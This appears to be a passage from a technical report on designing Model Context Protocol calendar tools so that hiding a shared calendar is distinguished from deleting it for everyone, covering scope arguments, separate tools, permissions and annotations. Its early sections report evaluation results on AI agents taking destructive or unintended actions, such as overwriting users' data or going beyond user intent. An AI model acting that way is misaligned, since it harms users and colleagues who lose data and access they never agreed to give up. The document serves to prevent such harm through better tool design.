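Training may not easily teach agents to ask, either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when the task left this unclear. The paper concludes that agents need examples of good questions, and that examples of mistakes alone don't teach them to recognise vagueness.

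*AM-Bench* (2026) separates requests with several reasonable interpretations from requests that omit something essential. Priya's "remove the Launch calendar" is the first kind, and "revoke his access", with no earlier mention of Tom, is the second. The benchmark compares each incomplete request with a complete version of the same task and records whether the agent asked a question. This design can show whether better information would have improved the result, which matters because an agent that asks more often doesn't necessarily do better. For example, if Priya's assistant asked "Are you sure?" and she said yes, it still wouldn't know which removal she meant.

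### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers' evaluations cover newer models, but they measure destructive actions more generally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether an agent can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data that are in its way. For avoiding overwrites alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for the earlier GPT-5.5. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

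OpenAI used to rely on extra cautionary instructions to prevent overwriting, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. It also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though it described the absolute rates as low. On a separate test of whether the model asks for confirmation when its instructions require it, Sol scored 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for a general category. These scores don't show whether Sol would ask before deleting a shared calendar, because that depends on whether its instructions cover that case.

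Astra appears to be considerably better than Sol. OpenAI says it is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The developer blog Tenten reports a larger difference in OpenAI's internal test of computer use, where unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra.

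Anthropic's results show a similar improvement between models, at least under difficult conditions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a destructive-action rate of 18–25% for that model and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators used *prefill*, meaning they wrote the beginning of the model's response and let it continue, so these rates don't predict how often either model would damage files in ordinary use.

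Newer models may well mistakenly remove things for everyone less often, for the same reasons that they make fewer other destructive mistakes. But deleting a calendar can be what its owner wants, so an evaluation that scores destructive actions without varying who shares the object can't show whether the model recognised when a deletion would affect other people.

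## Should each kind of removal be its own tool?

A developer has two ways to let Priya's assistant distinguish hiding a calendar from deleting it. A single removal tool can take an argument for who should lose the calendar, or each kind of removal can have its own tool. Both designs let the model specify who loses the calendar, which `remove(calendar_id)` does not. They differ in what a user permits by approving a call and in how much the model has to read before making one.

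### Three designs for the Launch calendar

The original tool, `remove(calendar_id)`, takes only an identifier and has one fixed effect, which for Launch is deletion for 12 people.

The developer could keep a single tool and add a *scope argument*, a parameter that says for whom the removal takes effect. MCP tools list their arguments in a format called JSON Schema, where `enum` gives the permitted values and `required` names the arguments that every call must include:

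```json
{
  "name": "remove_calendar",
  "description": "Removes a calendar in one of four ways. If the user has not made clear which one they want, ask them first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "calendar_id": { "type": "string" },
      "scope": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["hide_for_me", "leave", "revoke_one_person", "delete_for_everyone"]
      },
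      "person_email": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Whose access to end. Use only with revoke_one_person."
      }
    },
    "required": ["calendar_id", "scope"]
  }
}
```

The schema gives `scope` no default, and the server's code must not supply one either.

The developer could instead write four tools and name each one after its effect:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "hide_calendar_for_me",
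    "description": "Takes a calendar out of the user's own view. The user keeps access, and so does everyone else.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "calendar_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["calendar_id"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "leave_calendar",
    "description": "Ends the user's own access. Other people keep the calendar. To return, the user needs someone to share it again.",
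    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "calendar_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["calendar_id"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "revoke_calendar_access",
    "description": "Ends one other person's access. The calendar remains.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "calendar_id": { "type": "string" },
        "person_email": { "type": "string" }
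      },
      "required": ["calendar_id", "person_email"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "delete_calendar_for_everyone",
    "description": "Permanently deletes a calendar and its events for everyone who shares it. To clear it from the user's own screen, use hide_calendar_for_me.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "calendar_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["calendar_id"]
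    }
  }
]
```

| Question | `remove(id)` | `remove(id, scope)` | Four tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the model infer? | Only which calendar; the developer fixed the effect | Which of four values the user wants | Which of four tools the user wants |
| What happens if the call leaves out the audience? | Every call does, and the deletion goes ahead | The server returns an error and removes nothing | The tool's name already states it |
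| Does "always allow" for hiding also allow deletion for all? | The tool cannot hide | Yes, if the host remembers permission by tool name | No |
| Can a credential allow hiding but not deletion? | No | Yes, through a check on the argument | Yes, and the server can also leave the deletion tool off its list |
| Can the description be true? | Yes, if it mentions the other people | Yes, but it has to cover four effects | Yes, with one effect per tool |

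### Inference and missing arguments

Priya's sentence is as ambiguous as before. The model can still guess which removal she wants, and "delete for everyone" is a valid call with either the scope argument or the separate tools. But both designs now show the model the alternatives, and the words "for everyone" give it a reason to ask her.

The scope argument may work better here, because the model must specify an audience to write the call. A model choosing among separate tools might pick the one whose name most resembles the request, largely ignoring the others. No study appears to compare the two designs on ambiguous removals.

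If the model omits `scope`, the server can detect the omission. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers must validate all tool inputs, and clients should pass validation errors to the model so that it can correct the call. If the error only lists the permitted values, the model may just pick one. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends error messages with specific, actionable advice. The server could return: "Nothing has changed. Ask the user whether to hide Launch, leave it, end one person's access or delete it for everyone."

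The `person_email` argument is more awkward in the single tool, because only one of the four values requires it. JSON Schema can express such conditions, but software that handles tool calls may not enforce them. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, avoided one such construction, `oneOf`, because tool-call parsers don't support it reliably. The server must therefore check that a `revoke_one_person` call names somebody, and never treat a missing name as "everyone". With separate tools, `revoke_calendar_access` can require the argument.

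### Permission to hide and permission to delete

Some hosts let a user choose "always allow" for a tool so that later calls run without confirmation. Suppose Priya chooses it the first time her assistant hides a calendar, and the host stores her choice by tool name. If a single `remove_calendar` tool handles both hiding and deleting, she has also allowed her assistant to delete calendars for everyone. With separate tools, she has allowed only `hide_calendar_for_me`.

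A host could also store the arguments with each permission, but it would need a rule for which ones matter. Storing all of them would limit Priya's permission to the one calendar she hid, while storing none would extend it to deletion. The host should store `scope` and ignore `calendar_id`, but a general-purpose host can't derive that rule from the schema alone.

Separate tools also make it easier for a company to filter its employees' tool calls. In its July announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) shows an HTTP request that carries the tool's name in a header called `Mcp-Name`, so a company's gateway can block `delete_calendar_for_everyone` without reading the body of the request. The gateway can filter on a scope argument in the same way only if the server's developer marks the argument with `x-mcp-header`, which makes the client copy its value into a header too.

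Credentials can enforce a stricter separation than a remembered choice. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program gets only the permissions its work requires. Priya has permission to delete Launch, but she could connect her assistant with a credential that only lets it hide calendars. MCP allows a server to return only the tools permitted by a credential's scopes, which are the permissions attached to it (unrelated to the `scope` argument). If the server did this, her assistant would never receive the deletion tool.

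With a single tool, the server can still refuse `delete_for_everyone` when the credential doesn't cover it, but the value stays in the schema the model receives. The server could publish a shorter list of values to some callers, but then the same tool would accept different arguments from different callers, which would make it harder to document and test.

The server can't withhold the deletion tool based on who owns Launch, because the client requests the tool list before anyone has chosen a calendar. If Tom needs the tool for a calendar he owns, the server has to list it and refuse when he tries to use it on Launch. The server also can't hide the tool until the model calls another tool to unlock it. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), tool lists no longer vary by connection, and the specification also rules out changing them as a side effect of other requests.

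Clients may also cache the tool list. The specification's example sets a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so a client could keep offering the deletion tool for up to five minutes after an administrator withdrew the permission. For these reasons, the server has to check permission on each call, whatever the list contained.

An assistant could still empty the Launch calendar by deleting its events one at a time. A credential meant to protect shared calendars therefore also has to exclude the tool for deleting events, or limit it to events that affect nobody else.

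### Truthful descriptions

A description of `remove_calendar` can be accurate, but both it and the tool's annotations (hints about the tool's behaviour that a server sends to the client) have to cover four effects. A tool with one effect is easier to describe and to check against the API call behind it.

`leave_calendar` shows why that check matters. According to the description above, the tool ends the user's access. But a developer working with Google Calendar would probably implement it with `calendarList.delete`, which may leave that access in place. A more accurate name would then be something like `take_calendar_off_my_list`, and the description should add that the data owner can't use the tool. Similarly, `revoke_calendar_access` should return an error if Tom has access through a group, because the server can't revoke only his access.

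Microsoft's *Work IQ Calendar reference (preview)*, which documents a calendar server for AI agents, lists separate tools for cancelling, declining and deleting an event. Each requires only an `eventId`. The cancellation tool's description mentions that it notifies attendees. The deletion tool's description mentions only "a specified user's calendar", so a model could easily mistake it for the private option. But its full name, `mcp_CalendarTools_graph_deleteEvent`, suggests that it uses Microsoft Graph's deletion call, which also sends a cancellation when the organiser deletes a meeting.

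The split has another gap, because Microsoft's `updateEvent` tool can also cancel an event if its `isCancelled` argument is set to true. A user who chose "always allow" for updates so that an assistant could move meetings would also have allowed it to cancel them.

Glama's *delete_event* describes an Outlook server that combines the operations in one tool, which will "Delete or cancel a calendar event". The tool requires an account and an event identifier. An optional argument, `send_cancellation`, determines whether the tool cancels the meeting or permanently deletes the event, although its name suggests that it only controls whether an email is sent. The code sets the argument to true by default, so if an organiser's assistant omits it, the tool cancels the meeting for all the guests.

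For a guest, the same default should fail, because Graph lets only organisers cancel a meeting. The assistant might then retry with `send_cancellation` set to false and delete the guest's copy. That may be what the guest wanted, but the assistant would have arrived at that action by trial and error.

Another merged tool, `manage-event`, handles declining, cancelling and deleting, and can preview each action. It can also remove people through an update. Little Bear Apps' *How to Manage Event Responses* warns that the `attendees` field replaces the whole guest list, and that an empty list clears it. If an assistant tried to add Tom to a meeting of 40 by passing only his name, it would remove the other guests. Giving each kind of removal its own tool wouldn't prevent this, because an assistant asked to add a guest would still use the tool for changing events.

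Some developers write tool descriptions that direct the model to the right alternative. Glama's *cancel calendar event* reviews a tool whose description limits it to organisers, explains how it differs from deletion and directs attendees to a separate tool for declining. Glama gives it five out of five for usage guidance. The description of `delete_calendar_for_everyone` above also points to the hiding tool.

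### The case for fewer tools

Every tool definition takes up *context*, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that definitions and results can sometimes consume more than 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before an agent reads the request. The four definitions for Launch probably need only a few hundred tokens. But a server that gave calendars, events, folders and chats four removal tools each would need 16, plus more to reverse the removals.

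That would be a lot of tools by some developers' standards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has about 20. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, the bar for adding a tool is high because each one gives the model "one more option to think about". Google's *MCP Reference* also recommends smaller sets of tools, because an agent may perform better with fewer to choose from.

Anthropic's guide to writing tools warns developers against tools that merely wrap existing API endpoints. Google Calendar's API has four requests for removing things, and a developer who turns each one into a tool seems to be making this mistake. The guide also warns that overlapping tools can distract an agent, and all four tools could plausibly answer a request to "remove the calendar".

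The guide's examples of consolidation are different, though. It suggests replacing tools that list users, list events and create events with one `schedule_event` tool, which finds a free time and books it. Those operations are steps towards one goal, so merging them saves the agent several calls. Hiding and deleting Launch are alternatives, and Priya wants only one of them, so merging their tools saves only the text of the extra definitions. Anthropic also advises that each tool should have "a clear, distinct purpose", and `delete_calendar_for_everyone` fits that advice better than a tool that can do any of four things.

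### What measurements show about tool selection

Adding tools seems to make selection harder. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lists chosen by a retrieval system. The model selected the right tool 93.1% of the time from shorter lists of varying length and 87.1% of the time from lists that always had five tools. When the correct tool was listed but not ranked first, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. The extra tools in such lists are probably close matches to the request, as the four removal tools would be. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of tools grew, but the tasks with more tools were harder, so the number of tools may not explain the drop.

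These studies vary the number of tools given to the model. A better test for Launch keeps the available actions the same and changes only how the developer divides them into tools. Liu and colleagues did this with 168 operations in areas such as calendars, home security and car navigation. They wrote 2,748 requests and presented the operations in up to 32 equivalent ways. Across nine open-weight models, merging all the operations in an area into one tool lowered the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points. Splitting tools further than the original design largely preserved the success rate, even with more than ten times as many tools.

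One of their transformations matches almost exactly the choice between a scope argument and separate tools. It takes an argument with a fixed list of values and moves each value into a tool name, so `set_mute(zone, state)` becomes one tool for muting and another for unmuting. This had little effect on Qwen3-4B, a small model that succeeded on 77% of tasks with the original tools and 76% with the fully split ones.

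The 19-point loss probably overstates the harm from merging four removals. The fully merged tools combined 13 to 18 operations each, and Liu and colleagues found that merging related operations did less harm than merging unrelated ones. Two newer Qwen3.5 models lost less than 7 points even from the full merge. Two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, did worse with designs that exposed the operations from all 12 areas at once, which supports keeping the whole list short.

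Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, ran a similar comparison with nine small models on local hardware. They offered the same functions through 8 to 10 tools, four tools, two tools or one.

| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
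| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

The four-tool version divided the work into checking status, taking action, configuration and analysis, so hiding and deleting Launch would probably belong to the same tool. Its success is better evidence for moderate grouping in small models than for either design here.

A single tool can also work well if the model knows the API behind it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a 2026 study, found that an agent with one general tool for sending API requests recovered most of the advantage that agents with a full command line had over agents with purpose-built tools. With this kind of tool, Priya's assistant could call any of Google's four removal requests. But a user who always allowed the tool would be allowing all four, along with everything else the credential permits.

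Names and descriptions matter too, though perhaps less than the arguments. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models a request and several tools that could all fulfil it, changing one feature at a time. They estimated the chance that a model picks tool i as

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the feature under test and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that feature, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Changes to the arguments had the largest effect. Among the argument effects that clearly differed from zero, the median β was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46. Descriptions that explained the arguments also made selection more likely. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates, and when two tools differed only in name, models usually chose whichever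 came first.

This doesn't make `hide_calendar_for_me` and `delete_calendar_for_everyone` interchangeable. The names in the experiment were different labels for the same function, so no choice could be wrong. In a further test, closer to Priya's case, one email tool accepted a "cc" recipient and the other didn't. When the request mentioned a cc, every model chose the tool that accepted one, even when it was listed second. Otherwise, models mostly chose the first tool.

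"Take Launch off my screen but leave it for the team" contains the information needed to choose between the tools, as the request with a cc does, but "Remove the Launch calendar" doesn't. If models also fall back on list order for ambiguous requests like this, a developer could make the models' guesses less harmful by putting the hiding tool first. Model Context Protocol recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, so the developer can choose that order, although a host that combines several servers might rearrange the list.

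The experiment is also relevant to the name of the `person_email` argument. Renaming an argument from `to` to `recipient_id` reduced the email tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, apparently because the new name suggested an identifier, while the request contained an email address. Li and colleagues found that the drop disappeared when both versions had the same field description. A model that knew only Tom's email address might likewise avoid a tool for revoking access if its argument were Google's `ruleId`.

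These measurements don't show how often a model deletes something for everyone when the user only wanted to hide it. Liu and colleagues wrote requests that contained all the values the model needed, so their results show how well models express a known intention in a tool call. On that evidence, moving `scope` into the tool names shouldn't change accuracy much. The stronger reason to split the tools is that a user can then approve hiding without approving deletion.

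### When a scope argument is the better choice

A required scope argument works well when the options differ only in their audience and take the same other arguments. For example, a tool that deletes a message in a small Telegram chat needs the message and a choice between "for me" and "for everyone". Telegram's API makes deletion for everyone an optional flag, but a tool for agents should require the model to choose.

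A `scope` argument also makes sense when a server handles many kinds of object, or when the host asks the user to approve every call. According to the MCP specification, clients should show users a tool's inputs before sending them, so a user might see `scope: delete_for_everyone` and stop the call. This protection disappears if the user chooses "always allow".

Liu and colleagues found that putting a merged tool's arguments inside a nested object lowered every model's success by 19 to 73 percentage points compared with the original tools. `calendar_id` and `scope` should therefore be separate, top-level fields. For Qwen3-4B, a one-sentence instruction on how to call the fully merged tool raised success by 28 points, so a clear description may offset some of the loss from merging.

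A developer with room for only two tools could separate removals that affect only the user from those that affect other people. One tool would hide or leave a calendar, with a required argument to choose between them, and the other would revoke access or delete for everyone. A user could then always allow the first tool without putting colleagues' access at risk. However, this would also let the assistant leave calendars it can't rejoin without help.

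Developers can test these options on their own tools with fairly few requests. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, about a hundred requests per design ranked the designs much as the full set did (rank correlation 0.81). For removal tools, some requests should be ambiguous, and the scoring should record both whether the calendar disappears from the user's screen and how many people lose access to it.

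### Results that state who lost access

Whichever design the developer chooses, the server can make a mistake easier to notice by returning more than "success". An MCP tool can have an *output schema*, which lists the fields its result must contain. If Priya's assistant revoked Tom's access, the server could return:

```json
{
  "operation": "revoke_calendar_access",
  "calendar": "Launch",
  "people_affected": ["Tom"],
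  "calendar_still_exists": true,
  "how_to_reverse": "Share Launch with Tom again. His previous role was owner."
}
```

The assistant can use these fields to tell Priya exactly what changed. For a hidden calendar, `people_affected` would be empty. If the assistant had deleted Launch, it would list 11 names, and `how_to_reverse` would show that the deletion is permanent.

The server has to collect some of this information before it acts. After it deletes the calendar, it may no longer be able to read the access list, and it needs a record of Tom's old role to restore his rule. If the server can't tell who belongs to a group, it should report the number of people as unknown, because an empty list would suggest that the removal affected nobody.

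Names are more useful than account identifiers here. Anthropic found that replacing arbitrary identifiers with meaningful language made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks. Long lists of names still take up context, so for a calendar shared with thousands of people, the server could return the total and a few names, and offer the rest on request. Anthropic describes a tool that offers a similar choice between detailed and concise responses. In its example, the detailed response took 206 tokens and the concise one took 72.

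Error messages need the same detail. If Google refuses to remove the Launch calendar from Priya's list because she is its data owner, the server could report that nothing has changed and that `hide_calendar_for_me` will clear it from her screen. If the message only said "permission denied", the assistant might try `delete_calendar_for_everyone` instead.

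## What do the Model Context Protocol's annotations say about a removal?

A detailed result can help Priya notice a mistake, but her host has to decide whether to ask her before it sends the call. Names and descriptions help a model choose a tool, but the host's code can't reliably tell from them which calls are risky. MCP therefore lets a server attach *annotations* to each tool, which are fields with fixed meanings that code can check. Four of these fields, the *hints*, describe the tool's behaviour, but none indicates whether a call affects other people.

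### The four hints

Each hint is true or false, and a server may leave any of them out. The meanings and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol's schema. The client behaviour comes from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a March post on the protocol's blog.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
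| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (false means that it makes only additive ones) | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

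`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The schema explains `openWorldHint` by contrasting a web search tool, whose world is open, with a memory tool, whose world is closed.

If the developer of Priya's original `remove` tool supplied no annotations, a client that follows the schema would treat the tool as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own domain. These defaults are sensible for `remove`, but they also apply to an unannotated tool that only lists calendars, so the client can't use them to tell which tool is dangerous.

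Annotations can also include a `title`, a display name for people to read. A developer could set it to "Delete calendar for everyone", which would let Priya see who the deletion affects. The hints can't show this. However, a tool can also have a `title` outside its annotations, which takes precedence. If that title is "Remove calendar", the host will display the vaguer name.

### Why a client can't rely on them

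The protocol revision of 26 March 2025 added the hints. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how "a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The server's developer writes the annotations, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the server's code. A developer could mark a deletion tool as read-only by mistake, or on purpose to avoid a confirmation.

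Basil Hosmer argued in the same discussion that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. According to Model Context Protocol's March post, the maintainers compromised by calling all the fields hints, requiring clients to treat them as untrusted by default, and letting clients rely on them more for familiar servers.

The Model Context Protocol's July specification still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the March post, most clients in practice trust any server the user has chosen to install. Priya's host would then trust the annotations from an unknown developer's calendar server as much as those from a server her own company runs.

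The cautious defaults limit the damage if a client ignores the hints, because the client then assumes the worst. An honest developer would describe a deletion tool the same way, so setting `destructiveHint` to true gives the client no reason to take more care than it would by default. Setting it to false can remove a warning, so a wrong "false" is the error that could cause Priya's colleagues to lose their calendar.

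Even a correct hint doesn't block anything. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy says that many developers mistook annotations for a permission system like Unix file permissions. A credential without permission to delete calendars can stop a call to `delete_calendar_for_everyone`, while `destructiveHint: true` only gives the host a reason to ask the user for confirmation.

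### The hints for hide, leave, revoke and delete for all

How a developer should annotate the four calendar tools depends on what "destructive" means. The schema and the March post both contrast destructive changes with additive ones. Hiding Launch takes an entry off Priya's list, which isn't an additive change, so on a strict reading the developer has to mark the tool as destructive. The same goes for the other removals.

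Some developers use a looser definition. *Add metadata to your tools*, Arcade's guide for developers who build tools on its platform, bases the label on whether a tool can cause "irreversible data loss". It counts moving items to the trash as destructive if the service later purges them, but not archiving that the user can fully reverse. Hiding a calendar resembles archiving it, so `destructiveHint` would be false on this reading.

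| Operation | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint`, strict reading | `destructiveHint`, looser reading | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` | Affected people (no hint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | False | True | False | True | True | Nobody |
| Leave | False | True | False | True | True | Nobody |
| Revoke (Tom) | False | True | False | True | True | Tom |
| Delete for all | False | True | True | True | True | All 11 others |

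On the strict reading, all four rows have the same hints. A host that warns before every destructive call would give Priya the same warning for clearing her own screen as for deleting the team's calendar.

The looser reading separates deletion from the other removals, but it groups revoking Tom's access with hiding. Tom loses the calendar, but no data disappears and Priya can share it with him again. The schema leaves room for other choices, so a developer might still mark revocation as destructive because someone loses access, or mark leaving as destructive because Priya can't undo it alone.

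The looser reading causes a more serious problem when an owner ends sharing for everyone at once. This would take Launch away from 11 people without destroying any data, so a developer following Arcade's test could mark the tool as non-destructive. A company that enforced the rule "no destructive tools without approval", an example policy from the March post, would then let the call through, but would require approval before Priya could delete a private calendar that nobody else had ever seen.

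`idempotentHint` is true for all four because repeating any of them changes nothing further. A second attempt to delete Launch may return an error, but the calendar is already gone. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a guide to a software library for building servers, likewise marks a tool that permanently deletes a record as both destructive and idempotent.

If the connection drops while Tom's assistant is hiding a folder, his host can tell from this hint that it can repeat the same narrow call, so the assistant has less reason to try a broader one. But the hint means only that the second call is harmless, and the first deletion of Launch may already have done serious damage.

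### Why `openWorldHint` doesn't identify the audience

"External entities" might seem to include Tom and his colleagues, so a developer could reasonably consider setting `openWorldHint` to true for revoking and deleting, and to false for hiding and leaving. The hint would then match the last column of the table.

But the March post explains that `openWorldHint` concerns where a tool reaches and what its output might bring back. A web page can contain instructions from an attacker, so a client may check a search tool's output more carefully. If the hint were true for revocation because Tom is affected, a client would check the server's reply for untrusted text but still not warn Priya about Tom.

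What counts as the open world also depends on where the server runs. "External" could mean outside the user's machine or outside the company's network. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* says all the company's MCP tools set `openWorldHint` to true because they reach its backend. The table above follows that reading, since every removal reaches Google. A company that treats its calendar service as part of a closed domain would set all four to false. The hint doesn't distinguish hiding from deleting under either convention.

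### One set of hints for each tool

A client receives the annotations in the tool list, before the model has chosen any arguments. They therefore have to cover everything the tool can do. Let O(t) be the set of operations that tool t can perform, and let d(o) be 1 if operation o is destructive and 0 if it isn't. The tool's `destructiveHint` should then be

D(t) = max { d(o) : o ∈ O(t) }

where 1 stands for true. The single `remove_calendar` tool with a `scope` argument can hide, leave, revoke or delete. On the looser reading, D(t) = max {0, 0, 0, 1} = 1, so the developer has to mark the whole tool as destructive. A host that relies on the hint would show Priya a warning when `scope` is `hide_for_me`, although that call affects nobody else and she can reverse it.

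The developer sets `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` to true only if they hold for every operation the tool can perform, because a single operation that changes something makes the tool not read-only. If `remove_calendar` also had a value for previewing a removal, the tool would still not be read-only, because it could still remove a calendar.

With four separate tools, each D(t) covers one operation. `hide_calendar_for_me` can have `destructiveHint: false` while `delete_calendar_for_everyone` keeps `true`, so the host can treat them differently without parsing any arguments. This is another reason to split the tools, but only on the looser reading, because splitting changes none of the values on the strict one.

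Splitting a tool can't remove differences that depend on the object or the caller. Google's `events.delete` does more when an organiser calls it, so a developer who wraps it in a tool has to annotate that tool for the organiser's case. Tom's host application would then warn him about destroying a meeting, even though he is a guest and can only decline it. `delete_calendar_for_everyone` has a similar problem if the calendar has never had any other subscribers.

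### The open proposals

Developers propose changes to MCP in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). In November 2025, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed a remedy for worst-case annotations. SamMorrowDrums is Sam Morrow of GitHub, who also co-wrote the March post. The proposal describes a file tool that must be marked destructive even when a model only uses it to read. The problems it lists include needless confirmations and models avoiding tools marked "destructive".

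Under SEP-1862, a client could send the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server before making the real call. For Launch, this *tool resolution* request might be:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "remove_calendar",
    "arguments": {
      "calendar_id": "launch-calendar-id",
      "scope": "hide_for_me"
    }
  }
}
```

The server would return the tool's definition with annotations for that call, so `destructiveHint` could be false here and true when `scope` is `delete_for_everyone`. Clients that don't support resolution would keep using the worst-case values. A client could skip resolution if it wasn't going to ask the user anyway.

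This proposal comes closest to identifying the affected people because it tells the server which calendar the model is about to remove. The server could then look up who shares Launch, or check whether Priya organised a meeting, but it would have no standard field for the answer. The four existing hints could show that deleting Launch is destructive, but they couldn't include Tom's name.

The server would return a complete tool definition, which includes a free-text description. It might put the names there, but it is unclear whether it could. In the discussion, Connor Peet of Microsoft asked what a client should do if the returned argument schema differs from the original, and suggested leaving out fields that can't change. Under SEP-1862, the server is also expected to answer within milliseconds. Looking up one access list might be that fast, but finding everyone who loses a file when Priya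 deletes a folder could take much longer.

SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, proposes fields that would mark results as sensitive, private or possibly malicious, and record where they came from. A client could then track private data as an agent passes it between tools.

*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, describes an experimental Python library for SEP-1913 that also covers where inputs and outputs go and how severe an outcome is. A calendar server might declare a more severe outcome for deleting a calendar than for hiding it, and might declare that a cancellation sends email outside the company. But these fields don't identify the people who lose the calendar, and a private calendar full of irreplaceable notes could deserve the same severity as Launch.

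SEP-1984, "Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX", has a scope broad enough to include affected people, but nothing in the March post's account suggests that it covers them. The post quotes a maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, who said of an early draft that he couldn't see how a client "would behave differently" with the new annotations. That objection would apply less to a field for affected people, which would have an obvious use.

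MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a suggestion in a separate discussion, #2382, for a `reversibleHint` that would indicate whether a tool's effects can be undone. Developers could then follow the schema's strict meaning of "destructive" and still tell a client that hiding is easy to reverse. The short description doesn't specify who must be able to undo the effects, which matters when Priya leaves a calendar and only the owner can let her back in. The hint also wouldn't identify the audience, since ending everyone's access to Launch is reversible too.

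| Proposal | What it would add | Status | Could it express who is affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Annotations for a particular call | Draft | Only with a new field, or in free text |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Draft | No |
| SEP-1984 | Annotations for governance and user experience | Draft | Its subject would allow a field for this |
| `reversibleHint` | Whether the effects can be undone | Discussion | No |

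The statuses of the three SEPs come from Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an interest group on the subject in April. The protocol's index of proposals, with entries as recent as 5 October 2026, lists none of them as accepted or final. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced the main changes in the July revision, which concern matters such as sessions, routing, caching and authorization, so a developer today still has the four hints from 2025.

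The interest group can recommend changes but can't make them. Its open questions include whether annotations should vary between calls and whether tool responses should have them too. An annotation on a response would reach Priya's host after Launch was gone, but it might help the host display the names of the people who lost it.

### Testing an "affects others" hint

A fifth hint, `affectsOthersHint`, would be true if some call to the tool could change another person's access to an object or their copy of it. This hint is invented for this example and isn't in any of the proposals above. In the notation for affected people, the condition is that A*(u, o) is non-empty for at least one user u and object o that the tool accepts. The hint would be false for hiding and leaving, and true for revoking and deleting for all.

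Hungerford and colleagues offer five questions for judging a proposed annotation. They call the list tentative, but it is useful for judging this one.

If an annotation marked tools that affect other people, a host could let Priya choose "always allow" for hiding a calendar but not for those tools. It could also ask the server for the names of the people affected before showing her a confirmation. `destructiveHint` can't support either rule reliably, because on the looser reading it has the same value for revoking Tom's access as for hiding a calendar.

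A host can act on a `destructiveHint` of true even if it doesn't trust the server, because a needless warning takes Priya only a moment. It shouldn't accept false from an untrusted server, because a developer could use that value to prevent a confirmation before Launch is deleted. `readOnlyHint` has the same weakness.

The new hint would also need a default, and either value would have a drawback. The existing hints all default to the cautious value, which for this hint would be `true`. Every unannotated tool that can change anything would then appear to affect other people, including one that only sets Priya's reminders. If the default were `false`, a deletion tool whose developer forgot the hint would appear harmless to other people.

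It might be better to have no default and let a missing value mean "unknown". In the protocol's official C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* already defines `DestructiveHint` as a value that can be true, false or absent. When the value is unknown, a host could query the server or check the calendar's access list itself.

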